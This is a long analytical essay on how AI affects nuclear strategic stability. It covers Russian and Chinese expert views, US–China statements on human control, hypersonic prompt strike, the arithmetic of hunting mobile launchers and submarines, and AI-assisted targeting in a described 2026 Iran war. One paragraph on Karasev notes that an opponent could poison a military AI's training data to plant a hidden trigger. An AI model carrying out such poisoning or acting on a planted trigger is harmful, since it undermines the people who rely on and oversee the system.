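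The nine uses are ones that specialists thought plausible, and Boulanin and colleagues call the destabilising scenarios speculative. They expected the latest advances to take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities, which was too cautious. By the end of 2024, as Stefanovich recounts, Israel had used software called Lavender to pick out targets in Gaza. The US Space Force had also chosen software from Anduril to process data from military satellites, including early-warning satellites.

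### Karasev's test against the 1990 statement

In September 2020 Karasev took the 1990 joint statement as a starting point and asked how far cyber weapons and AI affect strategic stability. The first step is to estimate a technology's direct effect on the survivability of strategic weapons and on incentives for a first strike. Karasev wants the estimate to account for nuclear doctrine, because the same technology can affect a country that plans to launch on warning differently from one that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating.

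By this test, AI could either reduce or increase stability. If autonomous sea drones could find ballistic missile submarines, fewer submarines would survive and the incentive to strike first would grow. But software that interprets sensor data better would make a country that launches on warning, as Karasev says Russia does, less likely to fire by mistake.

Karasev then considers errors and attacks. An opponent could corrupt a system's training data to plant a hidden response that a particular input would later trigger. Feeding misleading data to a finished system could also distort its results. Older cyber defences are not enough against these attacks, because the attacker exploits the way the system learns and reasons and may never need to break into the network. The article's third part, on anonymous attacks and the spread of hacking tools, is mostly about cyber weapons.

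Karasev concludes that AI has an equally great potential to strengthen or weaken strategic stability, and that governments should include the new threats in the concept. The article doesn't justify "equally", because it gives plausible cases on each side but no way to weigh them, and Karasev admits that any assessment is hypothetical without experience of AI in nuclear command. The method is more convincing than the conclusion, because it shows that AI's effects can be judged by the narrow standard of 1990 without redefining strategic stability.

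Karasev also treats AI as one of several new information technologies, under a title that mentions only "cyber factors". If other Russian specialists classified AI the same way, that would help explain why few, if any, of them named it separately in the survey a year later.

### How national discussions differ

In *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability*, Nadibaidze and Miotto compare American officials' statements about military AI from 2014 to 2023 with Russian officials' statements from 2017 to 2023. They argue that the effect of AI depends partly on what policymakers believe about the technology and about each other's plans for it. They find that each side had come to describe the other's AI as a threat, in line with its existing view of strategic stability and its distrust of the other. These descriptions fed further misperception. Confidence-building measures might reduce it, but they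 thought improvement unlikely after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

This evidence from official documents supports Geist and Lohn's point about beliefs. But public statements are an imperfect guide to what officials think, because officials may exaggerate a rival's progress to win money for their own programmes.

Much of the Russian technical discussion takes place in military journals. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a bibliography from the London research group European Leadership Network, relies mainly on these journals for its coverage of early warning and the command of nuclear forces.

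SIPRI's East Asian volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman 2019), has the fullest collection of Chinese views from these years. It brought together essays by 13 experts after a workshop in Beijing in September 2018. The experts speak for themselves, not for their governments.

Li Xiang's essay is about survivability in the narrow sense. Li explains that China has kept a small retaliatory force of mobile missiles and has relied on "first-strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker could never be sure of destroying them all. If the United States used AI to learn the missiles' deployment areas, routes and launch sites, that uncertainty would disappear. China would then have to raise the alert level of its weapons, and both sides would be inclined to strike first.

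Li cites a 2017 experiment at the University of Missouri as a sign of what was coming. Researchers trained a neural network on 2,200 satellite images of air-defence missile sites. The network then searched for such sites in China with about 90% accuracy, taking 42 minutes for a search that would take a person nearly 60 hours. Fixed air-defence sites are much easier to find than concealed mobile launchers, and Li notes that the method had difficulty with camouflage. Li also advises the weaker side to use AI too, for example to plan missile routes around reconnaissance satellite passes.

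Cai Cuihong begins with the 1990 joint statement but argues that a narrow nuclear balance has given way to "complex strategic stability", which takes in conventional forces, cyberspace, economic ties and many more countries. Cai counts AI among the technical factors, both as "a new variable" in its own right and as something that changes nuclear and conventional forces. Of the analyses from this period discussed here, Cai's comes closest to listing AI as a separate stability factor. But Cai's test for including a factor is much looser than Karasev's, since it also admits energy issues and participation in international affairs.

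Cai's essay also shows how ideas travelled between countries. Its list of conventional military uses closely follows the five areas of the American Third Offset Strategy. It cites Geist and Lohn for the claim that AI is likely to break the nuclear balance by 2040, but they wrote only that it could, and stressed how much their experts disagreed.

The best-known warning failures are false alarms, in which a system reports an attack that is not happening. Saalman's own contribution points out that Chinese and Russian writers worry more about a "false negative", a real disarming strike that their countries fail to notice in time. This fear gives a country a reason to automate more of its detection and response, which would look reckless to an American analyst who mainly fears false alarms.

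The European Leadership Network observes that the debate leans towards seeing AI as destabilising, and urges governments to look for uses of AI that would stabilise their relations. The Chinese and Russian writers discussed here lean less clearly that way, because several of them see AI as a danger when the United States uses it but as a remedy when their own country does.

### What governments have put in writing

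Official statements have dealt mainly with whether a machine could decide to launch nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice that reach the president before any order. The promise is a unilateral policy, which a later administration can change.

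Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint text, but each government included the commitment in its own published account of the meeting. It is narrower than the American commitment of 2022 because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls it "low-hanging fruit", and has a point, since leaders have rarely wanted to give up this power. Even so, Boulanin and colleagues had placed agreed limits on AI, such as a ban on fully automated nuclear command, last, after measures to build awareness, openness and cooperation. The Lima statement went some way towards such a limit.

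Stefanovich is harsher about American efforts to promote human control, calling them "rather cynical" given the US military's own interest in AI for nuclear command. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, because a government can use AI to process warning data and still leave the decision to a person. Neither promise settles the harder question of whether that person would be deciding freely.

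In their May 2025 joint statement on global strategic stability, Russia and China noted "the need for further cooperation" on military uses of AI, as quoted in Interfax's *Russia, China to deepen cooperation to strengthen global strategic stability* (2025). They wanted to pursue this bilaterally and in multilateral bodies, above all the United Nations group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. That group works under a treaty on conventional weapons and focuses mainly on humanitarian harm. According to Karasev, its original tasks included considering the effect of such weapons on regional and global stability, but Boulanin and colleagues note that the effects of military AI outside armed conflict fall beyond the treaty's scope.

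After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

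The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. If it exists, the agreement would extend beyond nuclear weapons to conventional strikes and possibly missile defence. Until one of the governments publishes it, outsiders cannot tell what counts as involvement or which decisions it covers.

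The "SI" in that headline stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to adopt the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In American documents since that date, "Super Intelligence" may therefore refer to quite ordinary software. Geist and Lohn used "superintelligence" in its older sense, for machines that far surpass human intelligence.

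No government lists AI as a separate stability factor in these texts. Russia and China came closest in 2025, when they raised AI in a document about strategic stability, but in the passage Interfax quotes, they propose cooperation and do not claim that AI changes the incentive to strike first. Stefanovich does not mention AI among the new technological threats in Russia's 2024 principles of nuclear deterrence. Karasev could not tell whether the United States had AI in mind when it warned of threats to nuclear command in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review.

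## Prompt conventional strike against land-based missiles

Countries keep their land-based nuclear missiles in fixed silos or on mobile launchers. For most of the Cold War, only nuclear weapons could threaten either kind quickly from another continent. In the early 2000s the United States began developing non-nuclear missiles that might do the same. AI matters here mainly because it could help find mobile launchers, which have to be located before a missile can hit them.

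### From global to regional strike

Woolf's *Conventional Warheads for Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2006) reports that analysts inside and outside the US government wanted to put conventional warheads on the country's long-range ballistic missiles, which had been part of its nuclear forces for more than 40 years. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, wanted a non-nuclear way to hit valuable, heavily defended targets early in a war. The programme that followed, Conventional Prompt Global Strike, aimed to make it possible to strike any target on Earth in as little as an hour. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2018) describes a "niche" capability that would supplement conventional forces without replacing nuclear weapons. Congress generally supported the mission but restricted its funding.

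The simplest design put a conventional warhead on a ballistic missile. Nobody watching the missile in flight could tell it from a nuclear one, so the country under attack might respond as if the attack were nuclear. The Federation of American Scientists noted this concern in 2010, along with Russia's initial opposition to allowing such missiles under New START. The final treaty permitted them but counted them against the same limits as nuclear missiles.

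The Pentagon has since concentrated on boost-glide weapons, in which a rocket releases a glider that manoeuvres to its target at hypersonic speed. A glider is no faster than a ballistic warhead, but it usually flies lower and can change course. Its flatter path makes it easier to tell from a ballistic missile, but because it can turn, a Chinese officer who detected the launch could not be sure whether the glider was heading for an air-defence radar or a nuclear missile base.

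The ranges have also shrunk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the United States first wanted gliders that could reach deep into an adversary's territory, but more recently gave priority to short- and intermediate-range ones for regional wars. "Global" is therefore a poor description of the present weapons, although a regional weapon can still reach nuclear forces if based close enough.

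### Why Russia and China object

Russia and China consider conventional strike and missile defence together. According to some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service, China is concerned that American hypersonic weapons could attack its nuclear arsenal and supporting infrastructure, and that missile defences could then stop much of what survived. The strike would lower s in the retaliation formula, and the defences would raise d. These analysts say China wants nuclear gliders on long-range missiles so that its retaliation would still get through.

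American officials have given Russia and China some grounds for worry. In February 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that hypersonic weapons could strike distant, defended or "time-critical" threats when other forces were unavailable. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler 2024) gives road-mobile missiles as an example of such threats. This does not show that the United States plans to attack Russian or Chinese nuclear launchers, because Iran and North Korea also have road-mobile missiles. But Chinese planners have to consider what the weapons could do as well as their stated purpose.

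According to Sayler, other critics argue that the weapons lack a defined mission, add little to US military capability and are unnecessary for deterrence.

Some analysts argue that if both sides in a crisis have missiles that can quickly destroy well-defended targets, each may think it has to use them first. Sceptics answer that ballistic missiles have long posed the same threat at the same speed. This is a good answer about nuclear gliders, but it is less convincing about conventional ones, which a leader might be more willing to fire at a missile base.

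### What each country has in service

The American weapon closest to the original idea is the Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, or Dark Eagle. A battery has four launchers and up to eight missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) gives its range as 1,725 miles, or about 2,780 km. The War Zone's *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge* reports that Lieutenant General Francisco Lozano, who runs the programme, put the range at 3,500 km and said the weapon could hit mainland China from Guam. Guam is roughly 3,000 km from the nearest part of the mainland, so a missile fired from there would fall short at the lower range and reach little beyond the coast at the higher one.

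The Army planned to field the first battery in 2023, but flight tests failed in October 2021 and June 2022. On 19 November 2026 Lozano said that the battery was fully fielded and ready to deploy, without giving a date or place, according to UA.News' *US Army says first Dark Eagle hypersonic battery is ready* (2026). However, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's testers would not have enough data to judge the missile's effectiveness until early 2027.

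Under its Conventional Prompt Strike program, the Navy will fire the same missile from ships and submarines. *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, finds that the refit of the three destroyers that will carry the missile is 24 months behind schedule.

| Weapon | Reported range | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Eagle (US Army, conventional) | 2,780 km, or 3,500 km according to Lozano | First battery ready, about three years late; second due in early 2027 |
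| Conventional Prompt Strike (US Navy, conventional) | Same missile as Dark Eagle | First test from a ship due in 2027; submarines to follow in the early 2030s |
| Avangard (Russia, nuclear) | Rides on a long-range SS-19 missile | In service since December 2019, when Russia activated the first two |
| DF-17 (China) | 1,500 to 2,000 km | In service |

Russia's Avangard is a nuclear weapon. Moscow presents it as a means of retaliation that can get past missile defences, and each SS-19 reportedly carries one Avangard where it could carry six ordinary nuclear warheads. China's DF-17 threatens bases in its region but cannot reach the United States. For now, therefore, the fear of a prompt non-nuclear strike on nuclear missiles is mostly a Russian and Chinese fear of the United States.

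The United States plans a modest number of missiles, 224 for the Navy and 48 for the Army. The shared production line has a target of 12 a year, but DefenseScoop (2026) reports, from the same audit, that Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven. Building all 272 would take about 23 years at the target rate and around 40 at the current rate.

### Fixed silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so AI can do little to help find them. A strike's success depends on the accuracy, destructive power and number of its weapons. A conventional hypersonic weapon relies on the energy of its impact, which Sayler describes as enough to destroy unhardened targets and possibly underground facilities. A silo is small and heavily hardened, so a conventional warhead that misses by a modest distance will probably leave it intact.

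A generous assumption is that each conventional missile has the same 80% chance of destroying a silo as the nuclear warheads in the earlier example. At two missiles per silo, attacking 100 silos would take 200 missiles, which is almost three-quarters of all the missiles the Army and Navy plan to buy and nearly 17 years' production at the target rate. At GAO's figure of nearly $50 million each, they would cost close to $10 billion. The battery that Lozano declared ready could attack four silos with two missiles each.

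The defender could also launch on warning. A prompt conventional attack on a large silo force is therefore not a realistic way to disarm a major nuclear power in the near term. A few conventional missiles could still seriously damage the radars and command posts that the force depends on.

### The attack on a mobile launcher

Mobile launchers pose the opposite problem. Almost any warhead that lands close enough will destroy one, but the attacker has to know where the launcher is. An attack on one has seven steps.

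1. Detect. A satellite, drone or other sensor has to record something that might be a launcher. AI does not bring the next satellite overhead any sooner, but it can search everything the sensors collect. *AI and ISR*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, argues that launchers used to be safe partly because analysts could never sift so much data in time.
2. Identify. The attacker has to tell the launcher from a lorry or a decoy. Software is far faster than people at this, but it makes mistakes.
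3. Track. Sensors have to follow the launcher or find it again after every gap. AI can match sightings from different sensors, provided there are enough sensors in the right places.
4. Pass the data. The position has to reach the officers who approve the strike and the crew who carry it out. AI can save a lot of time here by combining reports and preparing the order. A government could save more by leaving out human checks, which would be a choice about risk and not a technical advance.
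5. Fly. AI leaves this step alone. Particle News' *Army Says First 'Dark Eagle' Hypersonic Battery Is Weeks From Fielding* gives a flight time of under 20 minutes over 3,500 km.
6. Hit. The missile has to arrive within its destructive radius of the launcher. If it carries a sensor of its own, image recognition could help it find the target in the last seconds.
7. Assess. The attacker has to find out whether it destroyed a real launcher. AI can compare images from before and after, but only once a sensor has taken new ones.

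Mobile launchers are hard to identify even with accurate software, because they are so rare. Suppose that 100 launchers are on the roads among 100,000 lorries of similar size. Software that recognises 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1% of the lorries will produce 90 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. Only about one alert in twelve is real, so the attacker needs a second source of information to tell which ones are.

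Launchers can also be found through the people and vehicles that support them. *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016) notes that launchers need a mobile guard force, and that most countries keep the warheads and their crews separate for safety. All these people have to communicate. An attacker can listen to their communications and follow their vehicles with drones, satellites, hacked security cameras or mobile phones. An AI system that compares many weak clues could find a convoy even if its launcher is well hidden, so AI probably helps an attacker most with this kind of search.

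### How far a launcher can go

A mobile launcher can move far between detection and impact. Suppose that a sensor records a launcher travelling at 40 km/h, that processing the data and approving the strike take 30 minutes, and that the missile flies for 20 minutes. When the missile lands, the launcher could be anywhere within about 33 km of its recorded position, an area of about 3,490 square kilometres.

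| Case | Age of the last known position at impact | Distance the launcher could travel | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes' processing, 20 minutes' flight | 50 minutes | 33 km | 3,490 sq km |
| 2 minutes' processing, 20 minutes' flight | 22 minutes | 15 km | 680 sq km |
| Instant processing, 20 minutes' flight | 20 minutes | 13 km | 560 sq km |
| New position sent to the missile 2 minutes before impact | 2 minutes | 1.3 km | 5.6 sq km |

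Cutting the processing time from 30 minutes to 2 reduces the area by about four-fifths. Even faster software would gain almost nothing more, because the flight alone takes 20 minutes.

An area of 680 square kilometres is still far too large to cover with conventional warheads. If one warhead destroys a launcher within 100 metres, it covers about 0.03 square kilometres, and the attacker would need more than 21,000 warheads to cover the whole area. At 40 km/h, a launcher moves 100 metres in nine seconds. To hit it with one conventional missile, the attacker needs either updates on its position almost until impact or a missile that can find the target itself.

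If a nuclear warhead could overturn or crush a launcher within 3 km, an attacker would need about 123 warheads to cover the larger circle and 24 to cover the smaller one, ignoring gaps and overlaps. Faster processing might therefore make nuclear attacks on mobile launchers practical long before conventional ones.

A heavy launcher may have to stay on roads. On a single road, the 22-minute case leaves about 29 km to cover. If each warhead covers 200 metres, the attacker needs about 147 warheads instead of 21,000, though each junction adds more road. Three convincing decoys for every launcher would multiply the number of targets by four. If cloud blocked a camera for an hour, the last known position would be 82 minutes old at impact, and the circle would grow to about 9,400 square kilometres. Radar works through cloud, but its coverage also has gaps.

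A launcher inside a tunnel is out of sight and may leave by another exit, but an attacker that knows where the entrances are can try to block them.

The example also assumes that the launcher is moving, but launchers spend much of their time parked. A launcher in a known garrison is as easy to locate as a silo and much easier to destroy. If a country disperses its launchers only in a crisis, far fewer may therefore survive a surprise attack than an attack that follows a long confrontation.

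### The argument over sensing

Two American political scientists, Lieber and Press (2017), make the best-known case that such forces are becoming vulnerable. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, they argue that countries have relied on hardening and concealment to protect their nuclear forces, and that technology is undermining both, as more accurate weapons defeat hardening and better remote sensing defeats concealment. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. According to Ludvik's *Article Review 88* (2017), they had begun questioning established beliefs about nuclear deterrence more than ten years earlier, in an article on American nuclear primacy.

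Most of Lieber and Press's evidence about hitting targets concerns nuclear weapons. In an earlier article, they argued that very accurate delivery would let an attacker destroy some nuclear targets with virtually no radioactive fallout. If that is right, leaders might be more willing to consider a nuclear first strike, but it doesn't follow that conventional missiles could destroy the same targets.

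Lieber and Press assume that satellites pass over the roads used by mobile launchers every 24 minutes, and that drones and other aircraft help fill the gaps. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to track launchers in real time when their crews use deception and concealment. They accept that AI might help a country find an opponent's forces in some circumstances, but think it unlikely to change the prospects for counterforce significantly.

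At 40 km/h a launcher covers 16 km between those passes, so the attacker would depend on aircraft, probably in defended airspace. This part of the reply will weaken as countries launch more satellites, because a launcher covers only 3.3 km if a satellite passes every five minutes. The point about deception will probably last longer, since more frequent pictures of a convincing decoy don't reveal which vehicle is real. Skeptics at RAND's 2017 workshop had made a similar argument.

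A harder problem for the attacker is finding all the launchers at about the same time. Once the first missiles land, the remaining crews will move, hide or fire. Suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. Against 20 launchers, it has a 36% chance of destroying them all. Against 100, the chance is 0.6%, and an average of five would survive. Even a 99% chance per launcher gives only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. A shared weakness, such as a broken code or an informer at headquarters, would make the chances less independent and could expose the whole force at once.

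Better sensing therefore threatens small nuclear powers most, and general statements about "transparency" understate the importance of arsenal size. Li Xiang's account of China's reliance on "first-strike uncertainty" is consistent with this. A larger force restores some of that uncertainty for China even if each launcher is easier to find, which is one reason to expect better sensing to encourage build-ups.

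Russia could lose much more of its nuclear force before its ability to retaliate would be in doubt. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) notes that experts do not expect Russia to lose its ability to deter with a second strike soon, even though some of its systems are under strain and American missile defences are growing. Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik might stay in the air long enough to be out of reach when an attack arrived, but launching it early for safety could look like preparation for an attack.

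Part of the disagreement is about the long run. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, an undated sample research proposal, describes one group of analysts who think the contest inherently favours the attacker, because accuracy and sensors keep improving, and another who think sensible investment can keep even small arsenals survivable. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats hunters and hidden missiles as two systems that evolve in response to each other. This seems closer to the truth than a steady trend in one direction. It also means that missiles could be more vulnerable for several years at a time, after a new search method appears and before the defender adapts.

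### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest public example of AI-assisted targeting. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. It used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance.

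*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. These totals are good evidence that AI can speed up the fourth step, passing the data and preparing strikes. They provide little evidence about the first three steps, because a fixed headquarters on an old target list counts the same as a launcher discovered that morning. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

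Identification appears less impressive. According to Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front, because of camouflage.

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) argues that the basic failure was that nobody had properly updated a military intelligence record.

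Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compiled and checked the target list. The base would have been a fixed target chosen well in advance, whereas the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Six months later, a Bloomberg investigation drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises its findings as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than these findings, which list AI as one of several contributors.

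The two accounts are compatible. Analysts could have left an error in the database, and officers could then have trusted a system that presented the old entry quickly and neatly. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, outsiders cannot tell how much each failure mattered. Faster processing did not correct the error, and a fast campaign leaves less time for someone to notice it.

Iran's mobile launchers are a closer comparison with hidden nuclear forces. On 8 April 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the campaign had "decimated" Iran's military, and on 16 April he told Iran's leaders that the United States knew what they were moving and where. But Iran had dispersed its launchers and kept moving them between sites, according to Western assessments described in The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*. Khaleej Times' *US intelligence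 shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that classified American assessments from early May found that Iran still had about 70% of the launchers. The White House rejected those assessments and insisted that Iran's military had been crushed.

Tunnels helped Iran too. American planners had few bunker-busting bombs to spare, so they often chose to seal the entrances of underground missile sites instead of destroying them, according to i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile*. Iran soon regained access to about 90% of its underground storage and launch facilities. The shortage of these bombs limited the attack at least as much as any shortage of information.

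In April, US Central Command asked for the Dark Eagle hypersonic missile because Iran had moved launchers beyond the reach of a shorter-range Army missile. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Deploy Hypersonic Missile For the First Time Against Iran* reports that no more than eight Dark Eagles existed at the time. The request shows that commanders regard mobile launchers as targets for prompt conventional strike, although it concerned Iran's non-nuclear missiles.

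The 70% figure does not show that Russian or Chinese nuclear launchers are safe. Iran's missiles were not nuclear, so the United States could tolerate missing some of them and keep hunting for weeks. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would presumably gather intelligence for years beforehand, concentrate on far fewer targets and perhaps use nuclear weapons. It might also strike while most launchers were still in their garrisons.

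Other differences make the nuclear case harder for the attacker. Iranian crews revealed their positions whenever they fired, but a disarming attack has to succeed before the first launch. The United States had local air superiority over Iran and still lost dozens of MQ-9 drones, the kind of aircraft that would have to fill the gaps between satellite passes. Russia and China have much stronger air defences than Iran. Nobody outside their governments and a few intelligence agencies knows how often their launchers move, how good their decoys are or how many launchers the United States can already track.

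## Finding ballistic missile submarines

Ballistic missile submarines, like mobile launchers, depend on concealment, but they have far more room to hide and are not confined to roads. In an MIT thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) notes that submarines are hard to find but not especially hard to destroy once found. The Trident II missiles on American submarines can fly about 12,000 km, so they could reach Beijing from most of the Pacific and Indian Oceans, the Mediterranean or part of the eastern Atlantic. For this reason, analysts usually treat submarines as the most survivable nuclear force.

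Antisubmarine warfare (finding and sinking submarines) lowers s in the retaliation formula. It was among the four stability factors that experts drew from the 1990 joint statement, and Cold War experience had shown why it mattered. American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, had followed Soviet ballistic missile submarines from port throughout their patrols, without modern AI. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalling that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines for this and other work, and they were much quieter than the submarines they followed.

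### Detection methods and their limits

Passive sonar, the main method, uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of machinery and propellers. It does not reveal the listener, but one set of microphones gives only a direction and perhaps a rough distance. Its range varies widely. Stefanick cites 2021 estimates by Chinese naval researchers of how far away American equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, east of Taiwan. A long seabed array of microphones could pick up the steady tones of a slow submarine at 30 to 63 km, but an array towed behind a ship could do so at only 1 to 6 km. Near Hainan, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by a further 20 to 30 decibels, or 100 to 1,000 times.

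Submarines have also become very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French ballistic missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Warmer water may help them hide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that sonar ranges will shrink in most of the areas it covers.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it works even against quiet submarines. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, and turn away before being detected. Active sonar therefore suits a country guarding its own waters better than an intruder that wants to stay hidden.

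A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Coy calculates that a detector ten times as sensitive would reach only slightly more than twice as far. The manufacturer of one current detector claims a range of 1.2 km, which this improvement would extend to about 2.6 km. An aircraft flying at 400 km/h would need about 130 days to cover three million square kilometres once with the current detector, and about 60 days with the more sensitive one.

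Some people claim that quantum sensors could detect submarines at 6 km. The current detector, which already uses quantum sensing, has a range of 1,200 metres. Because a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, a detector would have to be 125 times as sensitive to reach 6 km, and natural magnetic noise would still interfere. In April 2025 Chinese researchers published a test of a quantum magnetic sensor on a drone, according to 19FortyFive.

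A moving submarine leaves a wake that sometimes reaches the surface, where satellite radar can record it through cloud and at night. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. A ballistic missile submarine on patrol is normally both slow and deep. Lasers can penetrate the water's surface but not cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between 50% and nearly 80% of the time.

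Underwater drones can carry several of these sensors, but they have limited energy, while a nuclear-powered submarine can keep going for months. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy estimated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km in about 12 days at 9.3 km/h. At 19 km/h, it would run out of energy after 560 km, or about 30 hours.

### What machine learning adds

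Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. The only combination that improved detection was AI applied to passive sonar signals, and Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary.

The software learns from recordings to separate a submarine's faint tones from the noise of shipping, weather and sea life. Stefanick reports that the best results come from combining neural networks with ocean physics and older signal processing, and that performance still drops when the signal is weak. The Pentagon cleared that review for release in February 2024, so it is dated, but Sanchez reached a similar conclusion two years later. The US Navy is trying the same approach on magnetic signals. Ocean Science & Technology reports that the Navy gave Charles River Analytics a contract worth nearly $1 million for software that picks these signals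 out of interference.

False alarms limit this software as they limit the search for mobile launchers. A sensor network that makes one million classifications an hour, and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000, produces 240 false contacts a day. Making the software less sensitive would remove many of them, but would also cause it to miss more real submarines.

Machine learning can also combine faint signals from many sensors, as Breaking Defense (2024) describes. The best methods compare the raw recordings before deciding whether anything is there. This requires sending a lot of data, which is easy by cable but very hard for an underwater drone that has to stay quiet.

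The third use of AI is planning. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI could suggest where to search and help hunters react faster. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean collected ocean data and tried to train software by trial and error to track targets better than people do.

### Noticing, trailing and locating a whole fleet

Predictions about finding submarines often combine three different tasks. The easiest is detecting a submarine as it passes through a chokepoint, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Five seabed arrays in a line could cover the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 km wide, if each could detect submarines up to 30 km away, but it would take 25 if the range fell to 5 km. Even a perfect barrier only shows that a submarine went through. After a day at 10 km/h, the submarine could be anywhere in a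 half-circle of about 90,000 square kilometres beyond the strait.

Trailing a submarine keeps knowledge of its location up to date. The follower has to be quiet enough to escape notice and fast enough to keep up, and it usually has only the direction of a sound to steer by. The defender can send its submarine past hidden sensors that detect anything following it. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage in quietness that made trailing practical against the Soviet Union. The United States also had only 50 attack submarines in 2022 and would need them for many other jobs in a war.

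A disarming first strike requires the attacker to locate every submarine at sea at about the same time. If four are on patrol and the attacker has an independent 70% chance of locating each, the chance of locating all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. On average, 1.2 submarines would escape, and a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

| Submarines at sea | All located, at 70% each | All located, at 90% each | All located, at 99% each |
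|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 49% | 81% | 98% |
| 4 | 24% | 66% | 96% |
| 8 | 6% | 43% | 92% |

To be 95% sure of finding all four submarines, the attacker would need a 98.7% chance against each. As with mobile launchers, a shared weakness would help the attacker. If the same flaw made all four noisy, the 24% chance of finding them all could rise towards 70%.

Stefanick describes a more realistic search, in which ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese ones in three million square kilometres of sea. The assumptions favour the hunters, who know which zone each target is in, detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms and face no interference. They would still have only about a 10% chance of detecting all five within 60 days, and a 77% chance within 180 days. They would also have to keep trailing the first submarine they found until they had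 found the last.

Modest software improvements could make such a search more likely to succeed. If machine learning doubled the detection range to 20 km, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10% to about 45%. That would be a serious threat in a long war, but still a poor basis for a surprise attack. American submarines patrol an area at least ten times as large, so the same search would take about ten times as long.

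### The argument over transparent oceans

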